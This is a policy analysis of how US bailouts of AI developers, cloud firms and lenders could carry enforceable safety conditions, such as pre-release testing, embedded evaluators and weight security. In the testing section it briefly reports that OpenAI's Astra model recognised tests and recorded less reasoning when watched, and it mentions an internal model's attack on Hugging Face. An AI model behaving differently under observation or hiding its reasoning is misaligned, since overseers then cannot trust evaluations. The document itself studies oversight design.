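The administration funded the Intel deal with money Congress had already provided. Intel had won its awards in 2024 but had received only $2.2 billion in CHIPS grants. In return for shares, the government agreed to pay the rest and to drop the clawback and profit-sharing terms on the $2.2 billion. It can also buy another 5% of Intel if the company gives up majority control of its chip factories. Officials therefore traded enforceable conditions for shares that carry little control. A similar deal with an AI developer would set safety back.

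The US government got its golden share in US Steel because the president can block foreign takeovers that threaten national security. Japan's Nippon Steel accepted the golden share to get approval to buy the company. In September 2025 the administration reportedly used the share to stop US Steel from ending steel processing at a plant in Illinois. The power to review foreign takeovers is also in the Defense Production Act, but it does not expire. It would not help in a purely domestic rescue because there would be no foreign purchase to block.

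### Doubts about the stakes

Federal agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them. The Congressional Research Service notes that section 303 does not explicitly authorize the purchase of shares. The CHIPS Act does not mention such purchases either, although it lets the Commerce Department enter other transactions on terms it considers appropriate. Supporters can reasonably argue that a government allowed to give a company money outright may also ask for something in return.

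However, shares can give officials influence over a company without any discussion in Congress. The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 also forbids agencies from creating or acquiring a corporation to act as a government agency unless a law specifically authorizes it. A passive 10% stake in Intel probably does not break this rule, but full ownership of a rescued AI developer that then worked mainly for the Pentagon might.

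Few people have a right to sue, so the courts may never settle these questions, and a legally doubtful arrangement could last for years. The companies consented, and taxpayers usually cannot challenge federal spending just because they dislike it. Intel's other shareholders would have to show that the deal harmed them.

Congress could settle part of the question with H.R. 7688, which would renew the Defense Production Act until 2031. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026. It would allow the government to buy shares in a company under the act only if the government's total holding stayed below 15%. Another stake the size of the one in MP Materials would be slightly too large. The company would also have to be unable to raise more equity privately on reasonable terms, and officials would have to sell the shares as soon as commercially feasible. The bill would also abolish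 the emergency waivers that recent presidents have used for section 303.

By August, no senator had introduced a matching bill. The next Congress may be less friendly to such deals, since Democrats have promised to scrutinize the Pentagon's investments closely, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

### A developer that cannot pay for computing

Suppose a frontier developer owes cloud companies $6 billion over the next year but can raise only $2 billion. The Pentagon uses its models, but private investors have stopped funding its losses.

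The Fed would have great difficulty lending the developer the missing $4 billion. A program designed around this developer would break the ban on single-company rescues, even if four healthy rivals were also eligible. The developer would count as insolvent if it had generally not paid its undisputed bills for 90 days. Its most valuable collateral might be its trained models, which could lose most of their value when a competitor releases a better model.

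A loan under the Defense Production Act is more promising. Officials could argue that paying the cloud companies maintains a technology essential to defense. The $4 billion loan would need $480 million from Congress if the expected loss were 12%, or $1.8 billion if it were 45.6%. The administration could also buy shares under section 303, as it did with MP Materials, but the purchase would face the same legal doubts.

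Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, offers narrower help. If losses on a defense contract threaten a supplier that the military considers essential, officials can raise the contract price without getting anything new in return, but only by enough to keep the supplier working. A developer that earns most of its money from ordinary subscribers would probably not get $4 billion this way.

### A fund with bad data-center loans

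Suppose a private credit fund has lent $20 billion to data centers and borrowed $10 billion from banks. Some of the data centers stop paying, and the fund could sell its loans for only $14 billion. The fund is still solvent, but the banks refuse to renew their credit.

The Fed could open a program for every US lender holding data-center loans. If the program lent 75% of the loans' market value, this fund could borrow $10.5 billion and repay its banks in full. If the fund's loans were worth only $9 billion, it could borrow no more than $6.75 billion, and the Fed could refuse to lend to it on the grounds that it was insolvent. The Exchange Stabilization Fund could cover the program's first losses.

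The FDIC might also be able to take over and liquidate the fund. During the first 30 days, it could borrow up to 10% of the fund's reported assets, or $2 billion if the fund still valued its loans at $20 billion. Later it could borrow up to 90% of the fair value of the assets available for repayment, or $12.6 billion. But one fund of this size would probably not threaten the whole financial system, and the procedure does not apply to funds organized in the Cayman Islands, as many are.

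| Power | Developer | Private credit fund |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve lending | Very unlikely | Yes, through a program open to similar lenders |
| Exchange Stabilization Fund | Weak legal case | Could cover losses on the Fed's program |
| Orderly liquidation | No | Only if it is a US company and a threat to the financial system |
| Defense Production Act, Title III | Yes, while the act is in force and has enough money | No |
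| Energy loans | Only for a power project | No |
| Office of Strategic Capital | Perhaps a small equipment loan | No |
| CHIPS Act | No | No |

In a fast-moving crisis, officials would therefore find it much easier to help the fund than the developer, although only the developer has models to test. The Fed could try to reach developers by accepting only loans to data centers whose tenants agreed to safety testing. But the fund could not rewrite existing leases, and excluding many loans would undermine the Fed's effort to get cash to lenders.

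### Budget rules and later changes

Under budget rules, Congress must provide more money if safety conditions raise the expected loss on a loan. This could stop officials from adding conditions late in the talks when they have used up the appropriation.

The expected cost of a loan excludes the government's administrative costs, so the lending agency needs separate money to hire people who can evaluate AI models. It usually cannot pay these people from the fees it collects, because federal agencies must deposit most income in the Treasury's general account. A simpler solution is to require the company to hire a government-approved outside assessor.

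Officials also need an appropriation to cover the cost of relaxing a loan's financial terms later. If a developer agrees to a new safety test in return for a one-percentage-point cut in the interest rate on a $4 billion loan with three years left, the government gives up $120 million before discounting. Drafting the first contract well is therefore much cheaper than bargaining repeatedly.

### The need for clear terms

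In *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981), the Supreme Court held that Congress must state the conditions of grants to states unambiguously, because a state cannot knowingly accept terms it cannot determine. A company would make a similar argument against vague bailout conditions under ordinary contract law. The government could enforce a promise to give a named assessor access to every new model 30 days before its release much more easily than a promise to develop AI responsibly, which would be almost impossible to enforce.

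The agency also needs legal authority for the condition. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear law. Courts would probably still uphold a condition on a defense loan, because the law lets the president set the terms he deems necessary. The Fed would have a weaker legal case if it regulated the release of AI models through a program meant to provide liquidity.

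A rescue contract also binds the government. During the savings and loan crisis, federal regulators promised favorable accounting treatment to institutions that took over failing competitors. Congress withdrew that treatment in 1989, and in *United States v. Winstar* (1996) the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking its promise. Congress avoided this problem when it tightened bankers' pay limits in February 2009, because a clause in the TARP contracts let the Treasury amend them to comply with later federal laws. An AI rescue contract would need the same clause if officials expected safety standards to improve.

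### Unconstitutional conditions

The government may not use money to obtain what the Constitution forbids it to demand directly. This rule can apply even when the recipient is free to refuse the money.

The leading recent case is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had required most groups receiving money to fight HIV and AIDS abroad to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups objected that the policy would make it harder to work with prostitutes and would limit what they could say in privately funded work. The Supreme Court ruled for them 6–2, holding that Congress may choose which activities to fund but may not use the money to control a recipient's speech outside the funded program.

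Most safety conditions should be acceptable under this ruling. Requirements for outside testing and stronger security mainly regulate what a company does. Publishing test results involves speech, but courts are more willing to let the government require factual information about a product than a statement of opinion. A condition that made a developer endorse AI regulation, or stop lobbying against it with private money, would probably be unconstitutional.

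Rules about what a model may say are harder to judge. A ban on giving users instructions for making a biological weapon serves an obvious safety purpose, but a requirement to avoid certain political opinions looks much more like an attempt to control speech. The courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects the output of AI models.

A general rescue also makes it hard to tell where the funded program ends. If a loan keeps the whole company in business, the government can argue that the program covers everything the company does. The Supreme Court warned in 2013 against defining a program so broadly that any condition would count as part of it. Officials would face less legal risk if they lent money for particular models or computing contracts and tied each condition to the model or contract being funded.

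### What a new statute would have to supply

If Congress wanted a new law to support $50 billion of loans with an expected loss of 12%, it would have to appropriate $6 billion, plus a smaller sum for staff who could supervise the testing. The law would also have to name frontier developers as eligible borrowers, so that officials did not have to justify paying for cloud computing as support for defense production.

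The law should explicitly authorize safety conditions and set the most important ones itself, such as outside testing before release. Officials could then add other terms without having to argue that each one protects repayment. Congress would also have to decide whether safety or repayment comes first when they conflict. The Lockheed board and the 2009 pay supervisor mostly put repayment first.

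For the conditions to outlast the loan, Congress needs to say so and create a penalty that still applies after repayment, such as a fine or a court order. It could also authorize a golden share limited to safety decisions. The agency in charge would need the power to demand documents, which GAO lacked when it tried to find out who received Lockheed's bribes.

Finally, Congress would have to address help that reaches developers indirectly, as the Fed's bond-buying promise helped Boeing in 2020. It could require any frontier developer to accept the same safety terms before the Fed bought its bonds or accepted them as collateral. But if the Fed's announcement alone calmed investors, a strong developer could still sell its bonds privately without accepting the terms.

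## Which companies a rescue would reach, and what it could make them do

Public money could enter the AI industry at several points, most of them only indirectly connected to a company that trains frontier models. For example, UDN's *需求強！CoreWeave籌43.5億美元、認購金額破百億 成功壓低借款成本*, citing Bloomberg, reports that a special-purpose vehicle borrowed $4.35 billion in early December 2026 so that CoreWeave could buy Nvidia chips for a data center in Dalton, Georgia. CoreWeave runs the site with Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner that now also hosts AI hardware. CoreWeave will use the chips, which are the lenders' collateral, to supply computing power to Meta. Meta is the only frontier developer in the deal, and it does not need a rescue.

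### Who owes whom

Nvidia, which sells the chips, is in excellent financial health. It earned $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). But it has guaranteed some of its customers' obligations, and Observer's *Nvidia’s Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026) puts its maximum exposure at $118 billion. Up to $105 billion of this backs a campus in Ohio that OpenAI will rent from the developer SB Energy, $9.5 billion supports power and computer systems, and $3.5 billion covers neoclouds' leases.

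Nvidia does not owe the $105 billion today. The guarantee for each of the nine buildings starts only when that building is ready for use, according to the company's explanation quoted in ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026). Nvidia expects the first guarantee to start in its fiscal year 2029, which begins in January 2028. If OpenAI failed in 2027, Nvidia would lose a large customer but would owe nothing under the Ohio guarantees.

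A government that buys a data center in a rescue could end up owning an empty building with no claim on Nvidia, the guarantor. *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026) describes a clause in the guarantees that lets the landlord sell the building and keep the right to collect from Nvidia if the tenant defaults.

Nvidia has promised neoclouds further support worth up to $32 billion, but only if they find their own financing and get the computing capacity running. A neocloud that cannot borrow therefore cannot use this support and might ask the government for help instead.

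CoreWeave owed $46.8 billion at the end of September, according to Protos' *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early* (2026). Its net interest expense for the quarter was $846 million, four times its operating income. About 89% of the debt is recourse, so lenders can pursue CoreWeave's other assets if the collateral does not cover what they are owed.

Data-center owners depend on tenants like CoreWeave. Core Scientific signed 12-year hosting agreements with CoreWeave in 2024 and is now borrowing to build more. Whitcombe reports in *Core Scientific $1.125 billion AI data center loan* that the company drew $925 million in November on a loan that is due a year later. It plans to repay the loan by selling bonds in early 2027, which would be difficult if CoreWeave had stopped paying.

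Much of CoreWeave's money has come from private credit funds and asset managers such as Blackstone, Magnetar and Carlyle. KSL's *Private credit roundup*, a Reuters report, cites Carlyle's estimate that private credit may have to supply about $1 trillion for AI computing, more than half of what the industry now manages.

The developers' payments support most of this borrowing. Meta has committed $35 billion to CoreWeave and OpenAI about $22 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave's Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?*. Lenders do not value all such promises equally. Cape Fear Advisors examined the company's filed contracts in its newsletter *CoreWeave* (2026) and found a loan that advances 90% against one class of customer contract and 75% against another. Press reports identify the customer at the 90% rate as Microsoft and the one at 75% as OpenAI.

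### How a failure would spread

If OpenAI stopped paying, CoreWeave would lose revenue and the vehicles that rely on OpenAI's contracts could default. Their lenders could seize the chips, but would be selling them just as a major user of chips had disappeared. Lower chip prices would also reduce the value of the collateral behind other companies' loans. CoreWeave might then miss its rent, which would hurt the data-center owners and their lenders.

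If CoreWeave alone failed, the damage should be smaller, because Meta and Microsoft would still need the computing power and could still pay for it. Lenders could hire another company to run the chips, and shareholders and unsecured bondholders would lose the most. The main risk is delay, because customers have to pay only if CoreWeave delivers the capacity, as Cape Fear Advisors note. If construction stopped during a bankruptcy, customers might be able to end their contracts, and the lenders would lose that income. A modest bankruptcy loan to finish the sites could prevent much of this and would cost far less than taking over CoreWeave's debts.

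Circular financing makes it harder to contain a failure. In a typical arrangement, a chipmaker invests in a developer, the developer rents computing power from a neocloud, and the neocloud borrows money to buy the chipmaker's chips. Horowitz reports that in October the International Monetary Fund counted 14 such transactions since 2023, with about $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt. They were linked to $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments. If demand for AI falls short, the chipmaker loses sales and the value of its investment at the same time.

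Microsoft and Meta buy computing power with profits from other businesses, so the size of these sums does not prove that the demand is artificial. UA.News' *CoreWeave CDS spreads exceeded 1,000 bps* cites a Deutsche Bank estimate that CoreWeave has more than $100 billion of orders, about two-thirds of them from customers with investment-grade credit.

### The market fall of November 2026

Credit investors began to worry in October, a month before the worst of the fall in share prices. They can insure a bond against default by paying an annual premium for a credit default swap. ABC Money's *CoreWeave Credit Default Swaps Hit Record 1,038bp* (2026) gives the October prices below, and the German report *KI-Schulden* (2026) gives the November prices.

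| Borrower | Yearly cost of insuring $10 million of debt, mid-October | November 25 |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | $1,038,000 | $1,314,000 |
| SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI | $424,000 | $501,000 |
| Oracle, which builds data centers for OpenAI | $288,000 | $356,000 |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | – | $93,700 (November 20) |

These premiums give a rough idea of the risk of default. If investors expect to lose 60% of their money when CoreWeave defaults, sellers of insurance who charge a premium of 13.14% break even at a default risk of about 22% a year. Over five years that compounds to roughly 70%, close to the 68% that *KI-Schulden* reports. The true risk is probably lower, because sellers want a profit and few people trade these contracts. Bettors on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance of a CoreWeave bankruptcy by 2029 at 28%, though that covers a shorter period and a company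 can default without going bankrupt.

Share prices fell hardest on Friday, November 20, when the Nasdaq 100 lost 5.6% and finished its worst week since March 2020, according to Insider Monkey's *10 Most Popular AI Stocks on Wall Street Right Now* (2026). CoreWeave's shares had lost 48% since October 13. Investors doubted that AI revenue would cover the cost of building data centers, expected tougher regulation after the Democrats' midterm victory, and were unsettled by the temporary departure of Nvidia's chief executive. Higher interest rates had already made borrowing more expensive.

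Prices rebounded the following Monday but were falling again on Tuesday. On November 25 the yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 reached almost 18%, and Anthropic's shares were well below their $83 offering price days after they began trading, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*.

By early December, the market had recovered part of its losses. The 2031 bonds yielded 16.57% on December 1, and UDN reports that the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt fell by more than two percentage points that week, though it was still over twice its June level. Investors placed more than $10 billion of orders for the $4.35 billion loan. UA.News' *SpaceX raises $44B for Nvidia chips through SPV* (2026) describes a larger package of $44 billion for SpaceX, which develops the Grok models. A separate entity will buy the Nvidia chips and lease them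 to SpaceX.

CoreWeave told investors to expect a yield of 7% to 7.5% on its new loan, less than half the yield on its ordinary bonds. Lenders were willing to finance Meta's contract even though they distrusted CoreWeave. An official who looked only at the bond yield would therefore underestimate the company's ability to borrow elsewhere and ask for too much in return for a rescue. But CoreWeave also gives the new lenders first claim on the income from its best contracts, so it will have less collateral to offer the government if it later needs public money.

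### First in line for aid

Neoclouds will probably run out of money first. The research firm Gartner expects more than 80% of them to stop operating independently, according to The Daily Upside. But many could merge or sell their chips to stronger companies, so a neocloud would struggle to show that the country needs it to stay in business. Its best argument would be that important customers, such as a defense agency or a frontier developer, could not quickly move their work elsewhere.

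A data-center owner has an even weaker case for a rescue, since a new tenant can use the same building, though an unfinished building is worth much less. Horowitz reports that HSBC sold about $300 million of debt in Project Jupiter, a data-center development in New Mexico, for roughly 85 cents on the dollar. A 15% loss does not by itself justify public aid. A special-purpose vehicle has no claim of its own to a rescue, because its lenders can take the chips or the building and find someone else to run them.

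Lenders are the most likely to receive help early, because the Federal Reserve can already lend to them and officials could defend the rescue without defending AI companies. According to UA.News, trouble could reach lenders if rating agencies downgraded Oracle from BBB, because some investors allowed to hold only investment-grade debt might have to sell its bonds.

A frontier developer could appeal to national security more convincingly than a neocloud could, but it may need money less urgently. On Polymarket, the chance of bankruptcy by 2027 was 9% for both OpenAI and Anthropic, half the figure for CoreWeave. Nvidia is the least likely to ask for a rescue. It had $43.8 billion of free cash flow in its latest quarter, and it could save cash by ending its support for customers.

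The first rescue would therefore probably go to lenders, and they have the least control over AI safety.

### What each company controls

| Company | Safety decisions it can make | What it cannot decide |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | What to train, how to test it, when to release it, and how to protect the model from theft | What rival developers do |
| Neocloud or other cloud company | Which customers to accept, whether to report large training runs, and when to cut off access | How a customer tests or releases its models |
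| Data-center owner | Physical security, power supply and the choice of tenants | What software the tenants run |
| Chipmaker | Which buyers get chips, and what security or monitoring features the chips contain | What a buyer does with ordinary chips after delivery |
| Special-purpose vehicle | Almost nothing, because another company usually runs its assets | How anyone uses the computing power |
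| Lender | The terms of new loans, and whether to excuse a breach of existing ones | Anything the borrower has no power to promise |

Only the developer can carry out most of the conditions safety advocates want. For example, it can give outside evaluators access to an unreleased model or postpone a release after a bad result. It also decides how many employees can copy the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on other hardware, and the cloud company can't recover the weights by closing the developer's account.

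A cloud company can still report which customers use enough computing power to train a frontier model. California's law on frontier models applies to models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful calculations a second, would reach that number in about 29 days. The cloud company would know about such use even if it could not see what the customer was training. But it might not be able to distinguish a training run from heavy use of a finished model, and a developer could avoid being reported by splitting the work among several providers.

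Cutting off access is the cloud company's strongest power and probably the one it would least like to use. CoreWeave needs its customers' payments to service its debt, so if it disconnected OpenAI over a safety violation, it could default on the loans that rely on OpenAI's contracts. A government that had just rescued CoreWeave would also want to avoid a default.

Some companies have several of these roles. Google designs chips, owns data centers, sells cloud computing and trains frontier models, so one contract with Google could cover nearly everything in the table. But a company with that many profitable businesses is unlikely to need a rescue.

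### From the lender to the developer

Suppose the government rescues a credit fund that holds a tenth of a $1 billion loan to a data-center owner. The owner leases its building to a neocloud, which rents computing power to a developer. In return for the rescue, officials want the developer to let outside evaluators test its new models.

The fund can promise to ask for this, but it cannot change the loan alone. That typically takes the consent of lenders holding more than half of the debt, and the other lenders have received nothing from the government. Even if they agree, the owner already has its money, so it can refuse a new condition until it needs something from the lenders, such as more time to pay. The lenders could offer to cut the interest rate by half a percentage point, which would cost them $5 million a year. The owner might accept, but its lease probably gives it no right to tell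 the neocloud which customers to serve.

The neocloud would then have to reopen its contract with the developer, which has even less reason to agree. If the developer refuses, the neocloud can either drop the condition or lose the customer whose payments cover the rent. That rent repays the lenders, so if they insisted on the condition, they would risk not being repaid.

If each of the four groups (the other lenders, the owner, the neocloud and the developer) had an independent 50% chance of agreeing, the condition would reach the developer about 6% of the time. Even then, it would have limited value, because the contract would cover only the work done in that building. The developer could answer customers' questions there and train its next model elsewhere.

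Refinancing gives lenders a better opportunity, but mainly to bind the borrower. Core Scientific's new loan falls due in November 2027, and whoever refinances it can demand new terms, but the company's agreements with CoreWeave are due to run until about 2036. Officials would do better to set the condition before anyone signs a lease, and to require each landlord and cloud company to include it in their own contracts. They could then rescue a lender on the condition that it finances new projects only if their contracts contain such a clause, though this would not affect data centers already in use.

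The Ohio campus has one fewer link, because OpenAI will rent directly from SB Energy. If SB Energy needed a rescue, it could negotiate directly with a frontier developer. But OpenAI's leases run for 20 years, and a landlord in financial trouble is in a poor position to demand changes from its main tenant.

### The selection problem

The conditions of a rescue apply to the companies that run out of money, which may not be the ones building the most dangerous systems. The leading developers' finances differed widely in late 2026.

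| Developer | Signs of strength | Signs of weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Its parent, Alphabet, held $265.1 billion in cash and marketable securities | Investment exceeded Alphabet's operating cash flow by $9.1 billion in the third quarter |
| Meta | Investors readily financed chips that will serve its contract | The largest cloud and internet companies together spent more on investment than their operations brought in |
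| SpaceX | The notes for its chip leases received preliminary investment-grade ratings | The cost of insuring its debt reached a record in November |
| Anthropic | $16.8 billion of revenue in the third quarter, up 45% from the second | Its shares soon fell below their offering price |
| OpenAI | Nvidia has agreed to back its Ohio leases | Lenders reportedly advance less against its contracts than against Microsoft's |

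Alphabet could keep spending at that rate for about seven years before using up its cash and securities, so a rescue in the next few years would almost certainly not bind Google. A rescue would be similarly unlikely to bind Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic are more plausible candidates for a rescue because they do not have a large older business to pay for their models.

The selection problem would be more severe if only minor developers were short of money. OpenAI and Anthropic both compete with Google at the frontier, so a safety condition on either would cover some of the most capable models. But if five developers posed equal danger and only OpenAI needed a rescue, the conditions would cover only a fifth of the danger. They would cover even less if OpenAI's releases slowed down and its customers moved to rivals that did less testing.

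A breakthrough that makes a developer's models more dangerous also attracts investors, so the company is least likely to need public money when outside testing would be most valuable. By the time it runs short of cash, its rivals may have matched the breakthrough without accepting any conditions.

A developer close to bankruptcy may become more dangerous. It has reasons to cut spending on testing and security, and to release a model early for revenue. Laid-off staff may still know how to access the model's weights. Rescue conditions would apply at the right time to prevent these problems, even if they covered only one company.

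Officials could reach more developers by rescuing a neocloud than by rescuing one developer. CoreWeave supplies Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft, and reportedly Anthropic. If a rescue required it to identify its customers and report large training runs, the government would learn something about all four, including the ones that would never need a rescue. The reports wouldn't cover models that Google trains in its own data centers, and a customer that disliked the reporting could sign its next contract with another provider.

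## Safety and transparency conditions, and how they would be enforced

A bailout condition is useful only insofar as it adds to the duties a developer already has. By late 2026, several laws imposed safety duties on frontier developers, but most required them to publish information, and few allowed anyone to stop a dangerous release.

### What developers must already do

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they protect unreleased model weights and respond to incidents. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments (Brookings, *What is California's AI safety law*). They must give the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use only internally (bill text published by the law firm Sidley). New York and Illinois have passed similar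 laws, and from 2028 Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Each company writes its own framework, and the Illinois auditor checks whether the company follows it. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI said in a 2025 update to its voluntary framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*). A company short of cash would have even more reason to relax its rules. Forbidding a rescued developer to weaken its framework without the government's consent could therefore be useful, with few drawbacks.

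The state fines are small. California can fine companies up to $1 million per violation, according to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*, after legislators cut the maximum from $10 million. Illinois and New York can fine them $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). At its third-quarter 2026 revenue, Anthropic would take in $3 million in about 24 minutes. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that only the state attorney general can seek these fines, although employees in California can sue over retaliation.

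The EU AI Act is stricter. Providers of the most capable general models must test them, reduce the most serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the limit is $1.5 billion. The Commission can also order a model off the European market, but it cannot stop the developer from using or selling the model in the United States.

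The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each signatory promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, work with an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee this work. The accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A rescue contract could specify both, at least for the company being rescued.

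A contract should also state the developer's duties in full rather than require compliance with state law. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on frontier safety once a federal system is in place. If Congress overrode them before then, a promise to follow those laws would require nothing.

### Conditions that would add something

Two developers have proposed more demanding rules for the whole industry. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in June 2026, is a blueprint for a federal law. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published five principles for legislation. Officials could adapt many of these proposals for a rescue contract, though neither text is a bailout plan.

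| Condition | Developer's duty | Proof | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Submit each new model before release, and a risk assessment before training | A finished report on the version the company releases | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), or an assessor it approves |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders nearly the same access as employees | Access logs, and the evaluators' list of what they could not see | The evaluators |
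| Protection of weights | Limit and record access to every copy | Access logs and simulated break-ins | A security firm or a government agency |
| Incident reports | Report listed events by a deadline | Company logs that match the reports | CAISI and the evaluators |
| Pace limit | Keep a new model out of AI research for a fixed time | Records of computing use | The evaluators |
| Safety spending | Reserve money or computing power for safety work | Audited accounts and computing records | An outside accountant |
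| Board seat or veto | Get consent for listed decisions | Board minutes and release records | The holder of the seat or share |
| Custody of weights | Register every copy and give backup keys to a custodian | An inventory checked against the company's storage | The custodian |

### Tests before training and release

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei would let the government block "both commercial model releases and internal frontier training/deployments" that pose an unacceptable risk. Government agencies or organizations they license would do the testing, with a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions. In a June essay, Amodei had compared this approach to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

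OpenAI would also require CAISI to test the most capable models before public release, but the developer would make the final decision. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) objects that such a test is closer to advice than to a requirement. She points out that the rule would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests extending the deadline for a limited time instead of automatically permitting release.

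A rescue contract can avoid some of this problem. CAISI would have to test only one borrower instead of a whole industry, and the government could make it a breach of the loan to release a model without a finished report.

The contract also has to deal with inconclusive tests. Rodriguez says OpenAI's Astra model could tell it was being tested about half the time, and that it wrote down less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. A contract that only required developers to submit their models for testing would have allowed this. One solution is to let an inconclusive result extend the wait by 30 days, after which the developer may release the model only to a limited group of customers whose use it monitors.

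Delaying a model's launch would probably cost a company far more than the tests themselves. If a new model would bring in an extra $10 million a day, a 30-day delay would cost $300 million in revenue, while the tests might cost $10 million. The company could reduce the delay by giving testers an almost finished version while it prepares the launch.

Nobody can test a model before it exists, so a condition on training has to rely on a risk assessment, which might use results from smaller models and a check of the company's security. Amodei wants companies to write such an assessment whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally. The blogger thezvi supports this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but worries that a company could easily game the reports. He notes that Anthropic already has one document for California's law and a separate policy of its own.

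A developer could also avoid tests by presenting a major upgrade as a series of small updates. The contract should require a new test once the changes since the last test add up to a set amount of training or improvement, whatever the company calls the new version.

### Embedded evaluators

Amodei's third principle would give embedded evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to a company's safety practices and risk controls. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI in September 2026. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

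In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that OpenAI's agreements with evaluators are much narrower than what Altman promised. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's first assessment will last six weeks, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. METR had proposed a broad survey but will examine one large training run. The evaluators cannot read the company's Slack messages, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired called the agreements a retreat from Altman's promise.

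OpenAI has volunteered more access than any American law required, though with limits, and it has legitimate secrets to protect. A rescue contract that promised only "embedded evaluators" would probably end up with similar limits. Before the first payment, when the company most needs an agreement, officials should list the systems, meetings and records that evaluators can see.

Apollo's publication terms with OpenAI would be a reasonable starting point for a bailout's transparency conditions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. In a rescue, the government could also receive the uncut report.

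Anthropic has given a six-person METR team employee-level access. One security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners. Twelve evaluators would cost $12 million a year, assuming $1 million each for pay, computing and other expenses. That is a little more than the cost of one day's delay in the example above. The company would probably worry more about leaks than about the expense.

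Evaluators also need to be independent of the companies they assess. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Illinois will bar auditors from having a financial interest in the developer they audit, according to the government-technology vendor Carahsoft. A rescue contract could go further and prohibit the company from buying an evaluator, or hiring its staff, for two years after an assessment.

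### Model weights and incident reports

State law requires developers to describe how they secure their model weights but sets no minimum standard. A rescue condition could set one by requiring the borrower to reach a particular level on the five-level scale from the research organization RAND, which runs from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable nation-states. The borrower could have six months to reach that level, after which a security firm would test its defenses by trying to break in.

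Better security costs money and slows researchers down, because fewer of them can copy a model or work on it from home. A developer could most easily get around the condition by protecting the official copy while leaving older versions and partly trained copies on less secure machines, so the standard has to cover those too. Anthropic has shown that a developer can put security ahead of speed by postponing the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to better protect its model weights.

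Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and California gives them 15 days, but both shorten the limit to 24 hours in an emergency. The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. During drafting, legislators narrowed some of the categories in California's law to events that cause harm, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. As a result, a developer does not have to report the theft of its weights unless the theft leads to death or injury. A rescue contract could require a report of any unauthorized copy of the weights.

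The incident-reporting duty should also cover models the company has not released. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks for reports on incidents "involving deployed models". A duty worded this way could miss cases like the 2026 attack by an internal OpenAI model on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

Khan warns that defining a reportable incident can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later the government still had no settled definition. Officials negotiating a bailout can list a dozen events that one company's engineers would recognize, such as a model gaining access to a system outside its test environment, without having to define every danger to the public.

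Incident reports take little work to write, but they can frighten customers, so a borrower has a reason to classify an incident as a minor fault. Misclassifying incidents would be harder if evaluators could read the borrower's internal logs. Keeping reports confidential would weaken the incentive, but officials would then have to decide when to warn the public.

### Limits on automated AI research

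AI companies increasingly use their models to help build the next ones. Amodei worries about full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement. He proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model in research on future models. Regulators could extend the period, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), a report in the Greek financial press. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait.

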